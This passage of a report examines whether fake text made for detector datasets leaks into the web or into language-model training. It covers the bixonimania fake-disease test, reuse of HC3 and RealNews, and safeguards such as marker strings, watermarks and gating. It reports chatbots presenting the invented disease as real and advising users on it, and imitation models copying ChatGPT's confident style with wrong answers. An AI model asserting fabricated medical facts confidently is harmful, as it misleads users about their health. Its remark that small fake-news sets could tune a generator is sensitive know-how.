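Unauthorized copying of the restricted datasets is a reasonable fear, but no such copying has been documented. A leak of RealNews would be hard to prove, because someone with a similar file might have received it from an approved applicant or used the published code to collect the articles from Common Crawl. Even a proven leak would breach the licence without releasing deceptive text, since the articles are genuine.

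### Fakes that people and chatbots take for real

People have mistaken fakes from research projects for genuine work, including the SCIgen papers that ended up in publishers' databases. People other than SCIgen's creators submitted those papers, but in a more recent case researchers planted the fakes themselves.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania to test whether language models would filter out misinformation. The team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed) about it in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in Nature. The supposed cause was blue light from screens, and the symptoms included sore eyes and pink eyelids.

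The team made the fraud obvious to anyone who read the papers. The lead author's name means "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper states that it is entirely made up. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless described bixonimania as a relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fit. Some of these answers were to questions about discoloured eyelids that did not mention bixonimania.

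Scientists cited the preprints too. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. The journal Cureus retracted it 16 months later because of three irrelevant references, one of them to "a fictitious disease" (*Retraction*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026). The authors disagreed with the retraction. The preprint server has also removed both fake papers.

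The bixonimania team wrote its papers for the public web and wanted chatbots to find them, so the case is not an escape of detector data. A detector dataset usually sits in a labeled file that few people open. The case does show what could happen if someone copied a generated abstract out of such a file and posted it as a preprint, and a more believable fake would probably have lasted longer.

At least some of the chatbots probably found the pages about the disease through web search. Their answers appeared within weeks or a few months of the first posts, and developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it. If so, a fake can reach a chatbot's users without entering its training data, and deleting the page may be enough to stop it.

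Detector datasets could do more personal harm than an invented disease. *Lost in Speech* acknowledges that its rewrites may attribute made-up statements to real people and organizations. No source reports such a statement circulating as a real quotation, but it would look plausible because the rest of the article is about real events.

### Detector data in language-model training

Developers have trained language models on RealNews. Nvidia's researchers combined it with Wikipedia and two collections of web pages to make the 174-gigabyte training set for *Megatron-LM* (2019). RealNews later made up 9% of the training mix for a 530-billion-parameter model, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) lists it among general collections for training language models, rather than as a resource specific to fake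 news.

RealNews holds only articles from news sites, so none of this spread Grover's fakes. A company's use of RealNews does not prove that it breached the licence, since a company can apply for the data for research or rebuild it from the open code. The licence forbids using the data for profit but has no clause about models trained on the data, so it is unclear whether a company could sell such a model.

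*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) used RealNews's list of websites but not its articles. The paper introduced C4, a 745-gigabyte collection of cleaned English web text, and a 35-gigabyte version limited to pages from the domains in RealNews. A model trained on the smaller version correctly answered 73.7% of the questions in a reading test based on news articles, compared with 68.2% for a model trained on all of C4.

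This is reuse rather than a leak, because the researchers took every page from C4 and used only the domain names from Zellers and colleagues' work. They also published the news version, so anyone can now download a large set of news articles for training without filling in the University of Washington's form.

Generated fakes could also enter training data by accident. A developer's web crawler might collect a dataset from a public site along with billions of other texts. A model trained on them might then learn some of the false claims, or memorize texts that researchers later use to test it. Xu and colleagues deliberately trained models on test answers and showed that the second problem is possible. There is no comparable evidence that a dataset of generated fake news has made a commercial model less truthful.

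Fake articles that escaped into a model's training data would be a small part of it. A dataset of 10,000 fake articles of 600 tokens each would total six million tokens, about 0.03% of the 21.9 billion that RealNews alone contributed to the 530-billion-parameter model's training data. False claims about well-known events would compete with many true reports, but a few false articles on an obscure subject could still matter, because a model might have little else to learn from.

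### Detector data for tuning generators

HC3 is the clearest case of detector data ending up in a generator. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, wanted to know whether a cheap model could copy ChatGPT by training on its answers. This is a form of instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on requests paired with good responses. They used three sources:

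- about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, after filtering
- about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3
- 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public Discord servers

HC3 supplied about 31% of the examples but a smaller share of the text, because each ShareGPT conversation has several turns. The researchers left out HC3's human answers. They fine-tuned the 1.5B version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld in 2019, and two sizes of LLaMA, a newer model, and then published the resulting models.

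Workers on Mechanical Turk rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the additional training did not improve scores on tests of knowledge and programming, and sometimes lowered them. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style but not its knowledge. In one published example, the imitation model's answer has the same structure as ChatGPT's, but its explanation is completely wrong. The researchers mixed the three sources, so nobody can say how much of this came from HC3.

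HC3 shows that a corpus built to expose machine writing can equally well train a model to write that way, because the texts a detector learns to flag are also examples of the style, already paired with suitable questions. The escaped text was not deliberately false, since ChatGPT was not asked to deceive anyone.

The same study suggests that tuning for a narrow purpose takes much less data. Gudibande and colleagues generated only 6,000 factual questions and answers, and models trained on them came close to ChatGPT on that kind of question. Many fake-news collections are larger. LLMFake, for example, has about 12,300 reworked false stories, so someone who wanted to train a small model to write them would have enough material, though this doesn't show that anyone has done it.

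*Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (2026) uses generated disinformation to help find real disinformation. The researchers worry that their method could encourage others to fine-tune models to produce it. They used only models that were already on Hugging Face. They leave open whether anyone should publish a model tuned for disinformation, and how its makers could control it after release.

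Reuse can also be benign. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that researchers have added new examples to HC3 to make another detection dataset. A publisher can't tell from the download alone whether someone plans to do this or to train a generator.

### Labels and marker strings

The simplest safeguard is to label fake text as fake. *Lost in Speech* labels every rewrite as a synthetic alteration, and the dataset's description forbids presenting the rewrites as factual reporting. This should prevent honest mistakes by people who use the dataset as a whole.

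Most labels are stored separately from the text. In Roy and colleagues' table, one column has the text and two others show whether a machine wrote it and which one. In OpenAI's GPT-2 dataset, the file name gives the model and sampling method. A person who copies one article, or a program that keeps only the text column, loses the label.

A builder could instead write the warning into the article, but a detector trained on such articles could learn to recognize the warning instead of the deception. Users would have to delete it before training, which would leave their copies unprotected. A warning in the text may also achieve little, since in the bixonimania case neither the chatbots nor the scientists who cited the papers acted on it.

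Marker strings let language model developers exclude a dataset from their training data. A marker is a long random sequence of characters that would almost never occur by chance. The publisher puts it in the dataset's files, and developers can filter out every document that contains it. If a trained model can complete the sequence from its first half, its training data almost certainly included text containing the marker.

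The marker keeps the texts out of training data only if developers search for it and exclude what they find. A single marker at the top of a file is lost when a program splits the file into articles. A marker in every article survives the split, but it has to be in the human articles as well as the fakes, or it becomes another feature that gives the fakes away. Even then, a copied paragraph may not include the marker, and a model that fails to complete it may still have trained on the texts.

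### Watermarks, expiry dates and gates

A watermark is harder to lose because it is spread over the whole text. In one common method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the generator slightly favours words from one half. Anyone with the key can count the favoured words. If g of n words are favoured, the test statistic is

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

About half the words in ordinary writing should be favoured, so its z is near 0. A 200-word text with 140 favoured words has a z of 40/7.07, or about 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. The watermark survives copying and does not need a visible label, although heavy paraphrasing replaces many of the words and weakens it.

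In detector data, a watermark has the same drawback as a written warning, though a subtler one. It changes which words the generator picks, and a detector might learn that pattern instead of features shared by unmarked machine text. Propagandists will not watermark their articles, so such a detector could do worse on the text it was built to catch. Watermarking also requires control over how the generator picks words, which dataset builders have with an open model but usually not with a commercial one.

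An expiry date can close a download page or end a licence, but it does not delete the copies people already have. An expiry date might still be useful for fakes about a current election, which could do the most harm in the weeks after release. A dataset made of links expires on its own as the linked pages disappear, but this mainly removes the genuine text and leaves the published fakes.

Gating works best when the user doesn't need the files. Solaiman points out that a developer who hosts a model can withdraw access, which is impossible once someone has downloaded it. Some data can be hosted too. *Infini-News*, for example, lets researchers search its articles through a hosted service without downloading the whole collection. But a team that wants to train its own detector needs the texts themselves.

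For downloads, an application form at least gives the publisher a list of recipients. The publisher could also give each team a copy with slightly different wording, so that a leaked file could be traced to the team that received it, but only after someone had found the file.

### How an escape would come to light

None of the papers or data pages discussed here reports a confirmed escape of deceptive text made to train detectors. This is weak evidence that none has escaped, because the work they describe was meant to build datasets and models, not to look for stray copies.

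An escaped article would be difficult to notice. A machine-text detector might flag a fake article on a website, but it only classifies text as human-written or machine-written, so it could not show whether the article came from a research dataset or from someone who had asked the same model for a similar story. On the 1,200 articles from *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* and 73 human-written fakes, the best detector had an average F1 of 0.82, even with a threshold chosen on those same texts.

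Searching for exact sentences is more promising. Researchers could use the indexes in *Infini-News* to check whether sentences from a dataset of fakes appear in a huge archive of news. They would have to choose the sentences carefully. In PropaNews, most of each fake article is copied from a true one, so nearly every sentence would match the original report, and only the inserted falsehood would be informative. The search would also miss paraphrases. Outsiders couldn't search the training data of most commercial models, because the developers keep it private.

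Osmanovic Thunström's team could trace their fake from the preprints to the chatbots because nobody else had a reason to use the word they had invented, "bixonimania". Most fake news datasets are about real politicians, companies and events. If a false story about a real senator appeared online, its wording might be the only clue to its source, and a language model could remove that clue with a single rewrite.
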